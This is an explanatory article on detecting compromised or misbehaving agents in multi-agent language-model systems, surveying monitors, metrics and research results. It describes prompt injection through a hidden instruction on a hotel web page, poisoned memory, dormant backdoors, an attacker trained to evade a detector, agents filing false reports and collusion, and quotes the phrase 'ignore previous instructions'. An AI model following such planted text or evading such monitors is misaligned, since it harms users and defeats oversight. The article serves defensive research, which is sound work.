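# Detecting anomalous or misbehaving agents in multi-agent AI systems

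## What is a misbehaving agent, and how is its detection measured?

Misbehaviour detection in multi-agent AI systems means finding, among many AI programs that work together, the ones whose actions break the rules or expectations that apply to them. Its methods come mostly from computer security, where intrusion detection has been practised for decades, and from the statistics of anomalies. The problem has grown with the use of large language models, because programs built on these models read one another's output, and a mistake or planted instruction in one can mislead the rest. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for misbehaviour detectors, cites recent failure rates of 41% to 87% for multi-agent systems.

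*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a set goal. Most current agents consist of a language model plus software that gives it tools, memory and a way to exchange messages. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) built a small travel-planning example with three agents that post to one shared channel. A planner agent drafts the itinerary, a research agent looks up routes and prices, and a vendor agent proposes things to book. Suppose a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction for any software that reads it to recommend the most expensive suite. The research agent, the only one to read the page, copies the instruction into its summary. The planner then builds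 the trip around it, and the vendor agent offers only that suite.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They count a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. The number of models doesn't matter, so three agents running on the same model still count as three. A program with planning, criticising and checking steps counts as one participant if all the steps stay inside it.

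### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An anomaly is behaviour that is unusual relative to a baseline, a model of what normally happens. Misbehaviour is behaviour that breaks a norm, the standard by which someone judges the agent. The two overlap, but each often occurs without the other.

| | Harmful: breaks a norm | Harmless: breaks no norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | The vendor agent suddenly asks the others for an administrator's password | The planner asks the same question several times, for a good reason |
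| **Common** | An agent gets the last step of its reasoning wrong, as it often does | The research agent posts a train fare |

Detectors have trouble with behaviour that is unusual but harmless, and with behaviour that is common but harmful. Gosmar and Dahl tested the first case with 25 conversations containing legitimate repeated questions. Their behavioural check, which looks at patterns of messages and ignores content, flagged all 25. For the second case, Ma and colleagues ran agents on five language models through escape-room puzzles and found that between about 24% and 59% of final reasoning steps were wrong, depending on the model. Every one of those errors left the puzzle unsolved. A detector that looks for rare events will have trouble catching errors this common, since the baseline already contains them.

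Research papers use the word "anomaly" broadly. Ma and colleagues apply it to every failed action, which makes nearly a fifth of the actions in their evaluation set anomalous. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, uses it for any departure from normal or expected behaviour, then separates execution failures from safety risks. So a detector may score well on "anomaly detection" by finding arithmetic slips, even if it would miss an agent leaking passwords.

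Anomalies can also be classed as point, contextual or collective, and *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives everyday examples of each. A very large credit-card charge is a point anomaly because it is unusual on its own. A temperature of 35°C is normal in a German summer but a contextual anomaly in winter. A customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week produces a collective anomaly, because the withdrawals are unusual only as a series. Among agents, a slow series of innocent-looking questions that together extract someone's address would be a collective anomaly, and a detector that scores each message separately is unlikely to find it. *Anomaly Detection in Business Process Runtime Behavior* (2017) found that most existing work in its field concentrated on point anomalies.

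### Why an agent deviates

The most mundane cause of misbehaviour is error. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, notes that many security incidents in conventional computing involve no malice, as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. Reid and colleagues list six ways in which agents under a single organisation's control can fail without any attacker. For example, one agent's unreliable output can cascade through the others, or agents can reinforce each other's mistakes until they reach a false consensus. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues judged that most organisational risk came from agents too weak for the job, and much less from strategic deception. That judgement would be harder to make now, after the incidents of 2026 in which agents got into outside websites without permission.

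An agent may also misbehave because an outsider has taken it over, usually through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, like the hotel page above. Yang and colleagues also consider attackers who hold a legitimate user account, control one or more member agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the message router. Attackers who control infrastructure make detection especially difficult, because the detector may depend on records that pass through the systems they control.

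An agent may also pursue a wrong aim of its own. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) fine-tuned a language model on bad advice and insecure code, then placed copies of it in simulated competitions for social media attention, chatbot users and fish. These agents were instructed to follow the rules but broke them at substantially higher rates than control agents fine-tuned on benign data, although nothing in the harmful training data concerned marketing or fishing.

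Finally, a combination of agents can cause harm when no single one is at fault. Suppose one agent is allowed to share the dates of a traveller's holiday and another is allowed to share the traveller's home address. A burglar who gets both knows when the house is empty. Yang and colleagues describe published attacks with this structure, including harmless fragments of a prompt that become harmful once joined and truthful reports that steer a group towards a false belief. Similarly, Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that none of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that worked together in a breach in July 2026 looked suspicious individually.

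Yang and colleagues propose testing whether interaction matters to a failure by removing the link between the agents and checking whether the failure persists. If it stays much the same, the system inherited it from one agent. If it can still occur but becomes rarer or less damaging, interaction had amplified it. If it vanishes, the combination of agents created it. Some failures can't be tested this way because they consist of a relation between agents, such as collusion (agents coordinating against the system's norms) or a rigged vote, so the experimenter has to vary the relation instead of removing it. Examining one agent closely can reveal an inherited failure, but detecting one created by combination requires records of the exchange between agents. The evidence is thinner than the size of the literature suggests, because only six of 21 evaluations concerned with inherited or amplified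 effects ran the same attack against a single agent for comparison.

### Where the norm comes from

Research on agent societies, which predates language models, treats norms as permissions, obligations and prohibitions. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes these as what can, must and must not occur. It is harder to decide who should supply the norms a detector uses, because each source misses different kinds of misbehavior.

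A written rule is the clearest standard for judging misbehaviour. Ye and Steinhardt adapted their rules from real documents such as Meta's advertising policies, and a separate language model judged whether each agent had complied. Written rules don't cover misbehaviour that nobody thought to write down, such as using an authorised tool for a purpose the agent's owner never intended. Arora told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," and he expects many organisations to deploy agents without specifying that boundary.

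An agent's assigned role provides a partial standard for judging its behavior. *POIROT* (2026) has agents question one another to find out which of them caused a failure, and instructs them to look for output that contradicts an agent's own inputs, violates its role or conflicts with what the others report. But an agent can do harm while staying in role. In control-flow hijacking attacks, outside content passes through several trusted agents until it reaches one with access to code or email. Yang and colleagues point out that each step may look valid to the agent that receives the request.

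The main advantage of using past behaviour as the baseline is that no one has to write anything. But bad behaviour that goes on long enough becomes part of the baseline, a problem that *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes in security log monitoring. Another problem is the dormant backdoor, a hidden response that someone has trained into a model and that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers such backdoors undetectable by behavioural baselines because there is no anomaly before the trigger, and afterwards a monitor that doesn't know the trigger cannot tell the response from intended behaviour.

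The remaining option is to rely on the other agents. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) describes agents that infer a changing norm from the behavior of those around them. This works badly if many of those agents are breaking the norm, and Oren and Meneguzzi had to extend their basic method because it could not learn norms when violations occurred. Agents built on similar models may also share the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Ye and Steinhardt let agents report one another and removed every agent that was reported. The badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, and in two of the three simulations the system lost its compliant agents almost as fast as the bad ones. Scoring each agent's reliability over time, with growing penalties for repeated false reports, made the scheme much harder to abuse. Their best version removed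 half as many compliant agents for the same share of bad ones.

### Known patterns and departures from normal

Intrusion detection has two long-established methods. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known bad patterns, as antivirus software does with known viruses. Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it. Signature detection is quick and easy to explain, but it only finds patterns that someone has already described. Anomaly detection can in principle find new attacks, but it also raises alarms about new activity that is harmless.

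Gosmar and Dahl tested both signatures and a behavioural check. Their signatures were four text patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". In a set of 500 attacks, the patterns caught 130 of the 180 easy ones and none of the 320 medium or hard ones. They also flagged 50 harmless messages that contained the phrases. This test is somewhat unfair to signatures, because the difficulty of an attack in this artificial set largely corresponded to whether it contained the listed phrases. In a set of 50 longer hostile conversations, the patterns caught 23, the ones that escalated gradually or changed sender partway through. The behavioural check caught 40, including the escalations, message bursts and repeated probing, but missed every change of sender. Together the two methods caught all 50, but the 25 false alarms about repeated questions remained.

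Neither method takes a message's meaning into account. A language model can, and many newer detectors give it the message and prompt it for a risk score. This approach is closer to judging the message against a norm than to either older method, and it takes far more time per message.

### Where the observer sits

A detector can judge only what it receives, which depends on its position in the system. Gosmar and Dahl describe three basic positions. A sidecar runs beside one agent and intercepts its incoming and outgoing messages. It can block a bad message immediately, but it receives nothing from the rest of the conversation. A gateway sits between the agents, and all traffic passes through it. It can apply one policy to every agent, but it adds delay and can become a single point of failure. A continuous listener receives a copy of everything on the shared channel. It has the broadest view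 and doesn't slow the agents down, but it cannot stop a message before delivery.

A detector's position also limits the choice of method. On the laptop that Gosmar and Dahl used, checking a message against the text patterns took well under a millisecond, while a language model took more than nine seconds. That delay is acceptable for a listener, but a gateway that held every message for nine seconds would make interactive work impossible.

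Conventional security has the same division. A host-based system reads the logs, running processes and file changes of one machine, while a network-based system reads the traffic between machines, and NIST advises most organisations to use both. The advice carries over fairly directly to agents, because a monitor that reads only the channel will miss a file change that the vendor agent doesn't post about. A broad view has drawbacks too, because whoever runs the central observer collects everybody's sensitive data and has to be trustworthy. The view is also limited to one company. Arora told The Indian Express that when agents from two companies deal with each other, neither company can follow the whole exchange.

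### Counting hits and false alarms

A confusion matrix compares a detector's flags with the truth. This one comes from Gosmar and Dahl, who had the language model Gemma 4 12B judge 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 419 (true positives) | 81 (false negatives) | 500 |
| **Harmless** | 57 (false positives) | 443 (true negatives) | 500 |

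The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 419 / 500 = 0.838.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 57 / 500 = 0.114.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 419 / (419 + 57) = 0.880.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low: 2 × 0.880 × 0.838 / (0.880 + 0.838) = 0.859.

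Half of the messages in this test were attacks. In real traffic the share is usually far smaller, which lowers precision even if the detector stays the same. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also misleads when most actions are normal. In the evaluation set of Ma and colleagues, where 19.68% of actions are faulty, a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 80% of the time.

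A detector's score also depends on what counts as one case. The behavioural check that caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations has a recall of 0.80 when counted by conversation, but 0.325 on the same data when counted by message. The corresponding figure for attackers, the "attack success rate", also depends on how it is defined. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that computed one, and the definitions varied so much that 60% in one could describe a different event from 60% in another.

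Every number so far depends on a threshold, the risk score above which the detector raises a flag. Another model in the tests by Gosmar and Dahl, Qwen3 8B, had a recall of only 0.397 at the default thresholds on the half of the data held back for testing. With lower thresholds, its recall was 0.689, and the share of harmless messages it flagged was still only 4.1%, compared with 1.6% before. The model had already given many attacks higher scores than harmless messages, but those scores were below the default thresholds.

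AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the matrix above gives one point on it, with a false-positive rate of 0.114 and a recall of 0.838. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless messages score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

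Ma and colleagues used AUROC to compare 25 detection methods on their escape-room records. The best method trained on fully labelled examples of faulty and correct actions scored 0.88. Language models judging without any examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. AUROC also gives weight to thresholds no operator would use, such as those at which the detector flags half of all harmless messages, so an operator would still want to see the ROC curve itself.

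## What can be learned from one agent's own behaviour?

As an agent works, it leaves a record of which tools it called, what it wrote, how long each step took and how much text its model processed. A detector can check this record against fixed rules, the agent's past behaviour, a prediction of its next action, or its instructions. Fixed rules only need someone to write them. Comparing an agent with its past requires earlier records, and predicting its next action requires a model trained on those records. Checking against its instructions requires a language model to read every session.

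### Fixed rules on actions

In the travel-planning system that Gosmar and Dahl built, an operator could forbid the research agent to call a payment tool and stop the vendor agent from booking anything above $500 without approval. Ordinary software can check each planned call against such rules before the call runs. This check takes almost no time, needs no training data and makes the reason for any flag clear. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) discusses two earlier systems, AgentMonitor and TrustAgent, that follow an agent's written chain of thought as well as its planned tool calls and can block unsafe steps.

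Rules work well for actions that are wrong whatever the reason, such as a payment by a research agent. They help much less with the hotel page that contains the hidden instruction. In that case, the research agent reads a page and posts a summary, as it should, and the vendor agent offers a suite that may well cost $499. The operator could lower the limit, but then many honest bookings would need approval too.

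### Counts, timing and cost

A statistical baseline replaces the fixed limit with one derived from the agent's past. Suppose the research agent makes an average of 12 tool calls per session, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3. One day a session contains 24 calls. The usual score is the distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

z = (24 − 12) / 3 = 4

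An operator who flags every score of 3 or more will flag this session. A malicious page may have sent the agent round a loop of useless links. But a family visiting six cities, when most customers visit three, would also need about 24 lookups, so its session would score 4. An operator who notices this can measure calls per city instead. The family's trip then looks normal at four calls per city, while the loop on a three-city trip still stands out at eight. This kind of fix only works for harmless causes that someone has thought of.

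The threshold of 3 also rests on the assumption that call counts follow a normal curve, in which case about one harmless session in 740 would reach it. But call counts tend to be lopsided, with a few very large jobs, and when the shape of the distribution is unknown, the only guarantee is that no more than one harmless session in ten will score that high. The score also misses misbehaviour that doesn't change the number of calls. A research agent that copies the hotel's instruction into its summary still makes its usual 12 calls and scores 0.

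Solomon and colleagues combined many such measurements in LumiMAS, a monitoring system that logs when each agent starts and finishes and every call it makes to a language model or tool. From these logs it extracts numbers such as duration, token count (the amount of text processed) and tools used. It also converts the text that the agents' models produce into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The detector consists of autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal sessions rebuilds familiar ones accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error can serve as an anomaly score. One autoencoder handles the numbers, another the text, and a third combines the compressed forms of both.

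For each application, Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs, then tested the detector on another 200, half of which contained a failure. Although the autoencoders needed no examples of failure, the team used some to set the detection threshold, choosing the value with the best F1 score on a separate set that was also half failures. An operator with no recorded failures would have to guess the threshold.

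The combined detector did best on indirect prompt injection, with a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.03. In this attack, a malicious web page lured the agent into following one deceptive link after another, so the attack showed up directly in the counts. The detector failed on poisoned memory, where an attacker had planted false information in a database that the agents consult. It flagged 64% of the attacked runs and 64% of the normal ones, presumably because a false entry takes about as long to look up as a true one. The text-only version did somewhat better here, with a recall of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.38. Across all the test scenarios, the combined detector flagged about 28% of normal runs.

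LumiMAS sends every flagged run to a language-model agent, which assigns it a failure type from a fixed list or declares it benign. This step cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average, although the agent often mislabelled attacks as hallucinations (statements a model made up). Another language-model agent then looks for the source of the failure. It traced attacks better than the language-model judges that Solomon and colleagues used for comparison, but did slightly worse on hallucination and bias. The autoencoders take less than a tenth of a second per run. They may need retraining whenever an update introduces new behaviour, which could happen often in many agent systems.

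### Predicting the next action

Session totals ignore the situation in which the agent took each action. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) describes a detector that takes the situation into account. It was used on teams that had learned to cooperate in games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. These agents are not language models, and each picks its actions from a short list. After training, each agent gets a neural network for every teammate, which uses the agent's own observations to estimate the probability of each action the teammate could take. An attacker then takes over one agent, and the others look for actions that don't fit the predictions.

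The score for one action is the logarithm of its predicted probability divided by the probability of the likeliest action:

score = ln( p(action taken) / p(likeliest action) )

Suppose the network gives a teammate a 60% chance of moving left, 30% of moving right and 10% of staying put. Moving left scores ln(0.6/0.6) = 0, moving right scores ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69, and staying put scores ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. Dividing by the highest probability keeps an unpredictable situation from counting against the teammate, because if all the actions are equally likely, they all score 0. The detector averages these scores over the episode or over a recent window, and flags the teammate if the average falls below a threshold. The teammate is treated as anomalous if any one member flags it.

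Kazari and colleagues tested this in a hunting game, a food-collecting game and two battles from the video game StarCraft II. One attack controlled the victim's actions directly, and another tampered with its observations so that it chose badly. The AUROC was at least 0.96 in seven of the eight combinations of game and attack, and 0.87 in the eighth. In the larger StarCraft battle, detection took fewer than 10 time steps on average, out of a maximum of 150, with a false-positive rate close to 0. Detection was slower in the hunting game, where agents have only five actions and choose among them almost at random in the first few steps.

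These attackers were not trained to avoid detection, so Kazari and colleagues also trained one using knowledge of the detector. Its reward combined damage to the team with a bonus for keeping its own anomaly score normal. A larger bonus made the attacker harder to detect but usually less harmful, because it had to behave much like the agent it had replaced. The detector therefore usually limited the damage even from attacks it missed. This did not hold in the food-collecting game, where the attacker did as much damage as one that ignored the detector and was caught in only about 20% of episodes.

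Kazari and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The teammates may observe too little of what the victim observes to predict its actions, or the task may need such exact coordination that a small deviation ruins it. Both conditions seem common among language-model agents. The planner in the travel example never opens the pages that the research agent reads, and one wrong date can spoil a trip. Language-model agents also don't choose from a short list of actions. A predictor could estimate which tool an agent will call next, but much of the possible harm is in what the agent writes.

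### Uncertainty before a mistake

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tried to predict failure before the agent acts. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the probabilities are widely spread when the agent makes a choice, the agent may be confused. Most of their "rogue" agents are confused in this way, with no attacker or hidden aim.

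The main test was a guessing game for two agents. The Accuser knows what the culprit looks like but has no information about the ten suspects. Its partner, Intel, has descriptions of all the suspects but doesn't know which one is guilty. They exchange questions and answers until the Accuser accuses a suspect or the turns run out. A wrong accusation ends the game, so a warning after it would come too late.

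Wherever an agent's text names a suspect, the monitor measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. One measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is about 0.10 if the model gives one suspect 98% and another 2%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. The others are varentropy, the variance of −ln p, and kurtosis, which reflects how strongly a few extreme values dominate. The monitor takes the highest value of each measure in the agent's turn. A simple classifier, trained on 210 games with known outcomes, then estimates the chance of success from some or all of these values and the turn number. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor restarts the game, up to a limit of one or two restarts.

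With a single restart, the success rate over 180 test games rose by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. A comparison between monitors suggests that the gain depends on when the restart happens, and not only on having a second attempt. With Qwen, the best monitor raised the success rate from 59.8% to 70.1%. The worst of the trained monitors reached only 62.0%, although its games were almost as long, at 30.6 turns on average against 31.7. It also matters what is restarted. Resetting only the confused agent's last step left the success rate at 56.6%, slightly below where it began, probably because the confusion had already entered the conversation.

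The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In a simulated fishery, where agents must avoid exhausting a shared stock, the survival rate with Qwen 1.5 110B rose from 35% to 55%, or four more games out of 20. The confidence intervals overlap heavily. In the published version, Barbi and colleagues also report gains of up to 2.5% on code generation.

Barbi and colleagues then read through 50 cases in which the monitor had intervened. In 48% of them an agent had shared false information, in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect, in 8% it had lost track of its role, and in 4% it had forgotten something important. The remaining 24% showed no visible fault. The method depends on the agent being unsure, so it may miss an agent that follows a planted instruction with complete confidence. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which the makers of commercial models often provide only in part.

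### Reading the record against the instructions

*MAStitch* (Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with LumiMAS and uses its logs, cuts each log into pieces that cover one agent's work from start to finish. A language-model analyser reads each piece together with the agent's configured role, task, tools and expected output. It scores the agent's departure from these from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more serious departures, and explains the score. Using a tool unrelated to the task, for example, would be a serious departure. A second analyser reads these results in order and estimates whether the multi-agent system as a whole is compromised. A high enough value from either analyser raises an alert.

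Vaknin and colleagues compared this with LumiMAS and with a plain judge, a language model prompted to look for anomalies in the log. Each pair below gives recall, then the false-positive rate, from 200 runs per attack.

| Attack | LumiMAS | Plain judge | MAStitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in the user's prompt | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.01 |
| Prompt that exhausts resources | 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.90 / 0.00 |
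| Backdoor in the prompt | 0.51 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.11 | 0.86 / 0.01 |
| Malicious web page | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.99 / 0.06 |
| Poisoned memory | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.06 | 0.96 / 0.08 |
| Insecure code | 0.68 / 0.36 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.87 / 0.31 |

LumiMAS and the plain judge have nearly opposite weaknesses. The exhausting prompt makes an agent produce output in an invalid format, which uses up time and tokens. This shows clearly in the counts, but the judge missed 86% of these runs. Poisoned memory leaves the counts almost unchanged, and the judge caught nearly all of it. MAStitch did reasonably well on both, with an average recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.08. It took about 13 seconds and 60,000 tokens per run. The last row makes the language models look slightly more useful than they are, because the researchers used Bandit, a conventional code scanner, to decide which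 runs contained insecure code. Running Bandit alone would therefore have given a perfect score with very little computation.

It is less clear that the job descriptions account for the success. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84 when Vaknin and colleagues removed them, but was 0.85 when they also removed the analysers' web-search tool. Dividing the log into pieces and combining the results may matter as much as the comparison with a role.

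Results for language-model judges also vary widely with the model and the prompt. On the malicious web page, the plain judge Solomon and colleagues built with GPT-4o flagged 81% of normal runs, while the one Vaknin and colleagues built with GPT-4.1 mini flagged 20%. One published figure is therefore weak evidence of how another judge will perform. A judge also has to read whatever the attacker wrote, so the attacker may be able to influence it too, as Vaknin and colleagues acknowledge.

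### Which agent caused the failure?

Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent was responsible for a known failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

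Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset named Who&When. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, taking 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o then tried to identify the responsible agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. The results are averages over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task.

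| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The headline accuracies of 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step came from different methods. The method that was best at identifying the agent was worse than chance at identifying the step. An operator who used it to decide which agent to remove after each failure would have removed the wrong one nearly half the time. Step accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps.

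An approximate answer is sometimes enough. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced another collection of failures called TraceElephant, also reports accuracy when answers within a fixed number of steps of the mistake count as correct. With a tolerance of five steps, the method that reads the whole log at once found 43.1% of the mistakes in the hand-built system of Zhang and colleagues. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across that system's logs. This suggests that attribution is more useful for finding a weak component over many runs than for identifying the cause of a single failure.

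Newer models do considerably better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent commercial models on Who&When, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases. They found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short, generated logs and 25% to 39% of the long, hand-built ones. Seven small open models did much worse. None of them found the right step in more than 24% of the generated logs or 18% of the hand-built ones, with any of three prompting methods. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless see no clear trend with model size or capability. Judging by the percentages, the test sets probably held only 63 and 28 failures, so small differences between the commercial models mean little. The small models' internal activations contained more information about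 the faulty step than their answers did.

Training a detector on labelled failures can produce much higher accuracy, but mostly on artificial mistakes. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to rank the steps of a failed run by their words and fragments of words. It found the exact step in 90.9% of failures that researchers had created by injecting an error, but in only 27.1% of natural failures in TraceElephant and 37.5% in another collection, CatchBench. With the content words masked, it still found 86.8% of the injected errors, which suggests that injection leaves traces in the log's structure that real mistakes lack. On agent frameworks it had not trained on, the model found only 49.0% of the injected errors, about the same as always choosing the last step. Using the model to produce a shortlist is more realistic, since the faulty step was among its top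 three choices in 77.8% of the CatchBench failures.

All of these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes this, and its dataset keeps the separate judgements and reasons of several annotators. The objection seems right for cases like the hotel page, where the research agent copied the hidden instruction and the planner built a trip around it without checking. Correcting either mistake would have saved the trip, so both are decisive. The research agent gets the blame under the rule that the earliest decisive mistake counts, but the operator might do better to fix the planner, which would then also catch bad summaries from other sources.

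## What do the messages between agents reveal?

A compromised vendor agent could finish its work in the usual number of steps while repeatedly pressing the other agents to book the expensive suite. Its own record might look ordinary, but its messages would stand out when compared with those of the other agents. Several detectors make this comparison on a communication graph, whose nodes are agents and whose edges are the messages between them. Edges have a direction, so an edge from the research agent to the planner means that the planner reads what the research agent writes.

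Most tests use four network shapes. In a chain, each agent passes messages to the next. In a tree, messages branch out from one agent. In a star, a central agent links to all the others. A random graph links agents by chance.

To compare messages, the detector converts each one into a vector, as LumiMAS does with agents' text. The detector uses an embedding model, a small language model whose vectors have several hundred numbers. The vector of an agent's messages becomes the label of that agent's node in the graph. A graph neural network then updates each node's vector by mixing in the vectors of the agents whose messages that agent reads. After two updates, each node's vector also contains information from agents two steps away.

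### Five agents, one of them compromised

Suppose the travel system has grown to five agents that all read one another's messages, and an attacker has taken over the vendor agent. The others are discussing mid-priced hotels while the vendor agent argues for the suite. Suppose also that each message's embedding is a vector of only two numbers, and the second is high when the message promotes the suite. The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such a clear meaning.

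| Agent | Message vector | After mixing | Attack probability | Rebuilding error | Distance from theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.84, 0.16) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Research | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Reviewer | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Budget | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.76, 0.24) | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Vendor | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.73 | 1.28 | 0.91 |

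Mixing here means taking half of an agent's own vector and half of the average of the other four. The last three columns are simplified versions of three kinds of detector:

- The attack probability is 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is 10 times the second mixed number, minus 4. A real classifier would learn these weights from labelled attacks. For the vendor, z = 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1, which gives 0.73.
- The rebuilding error measures how badly the other agents' messages predict this one. The average of the other four vectors is (0.9, 0.1), so the vendor's error is (0.1 − 0.9)² + (0.9 − 0.1)² = 1.28.
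- The theme is the average of all five message vectors, (0.74, 0.26). The vendor's distance from it is √(0.64² + 0.64²) = 0.91.

All three single out the vendor. Mixing has the drawback of making the agents look more alike. In this example, the vendor's distance would fall from 0.91 to 0.34 if the last column used the mixed vectors.

### Learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a graph neural network on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. At the end of each round, their detector embeds what each agent has written so far and places the result on its node. It also embeds the messages sent along each edge. The network mixes these vectors, and a final scoring function f turns each agent's mixed vector h into a probability:

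p(agent is compromised) = 1 / (1 + e^−f(h))

During training, the penalty for each agent is −ln p if it is an attacker and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. A score of p = 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 for a real attacker and 1.31 for an honest agent. Once in use, the detector cuts every outgoing edge of a flagged agent before the next round. The agent can still read the other agents' messages, but they no longer receive its messages.

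Wang and colleagues tested three attacks. In prompt injection, they instructed some agents to argue for a wrong answer. In the tool attack, an attacker agent found an instruction hidden in a tool's output and passed it on. In the memory attack, the attacker agents had false information in their memory and tried to convince the other agents of it. They ran the tests on all four network shapes and five language models, but compared their defence only with having no defence.

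The results measure the share of agents behaving maliciously or incorrectly, including those making ordinary mistakes. Among DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star and answering common-sense questions, 25% were wrong at the start. After three rounds of discussion, this rose to 74% without the defence but only 29% with it. The defence therefore prevented most of the spread but did little about existing errors. In grade-school mathematics, the attackers had little influence to begin with, and the defence changed little.

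The defence also made some systems worse. Under the tool attack, agents built on Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved more often with the defence in all four shapes. In the star, the share rose from 17% to 25%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the increase. They had trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents, so it may have cut off the wrong agents when another model wrote the messages. An operator who changes models should probably test the detector again.

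The detector performed better when the number of agents changed. After training on systems of eight agents, it worked on systems of 20 to 80 without retraining. In the 65-agent system, 51% of agents were misbehaving after three rounds without the defence and 12% with it. In the 80-agent system, the figures were 23% and 2%.

### Rebuilding the conversation

Labelled examples of attacks are hard to collect, especially for attacks that nobody has seen yet. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) doesn't need them. It represents the agents' exchanges as a graph in which each node is one agent in one round, and edges run from the messages of one round to the agents that read them in the next. It then looks for agents whose messages and links are hard to reconstruct.

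A graph neural network compresses each round, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the current round with the earlier ones. One decoder then tries to rebuild each agent's message vector, and another tries to rebuild the links. If x is an agent's real vector and x̂ the rebuilt one, its message error is ‖x − x̂‖². Its link error is the size of the difference between its real and rebuilt rows in the table of who reads whom. In training, the detector minimises a weighted sum:

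loss = α × (average message error) + (1 − α) × (link error)

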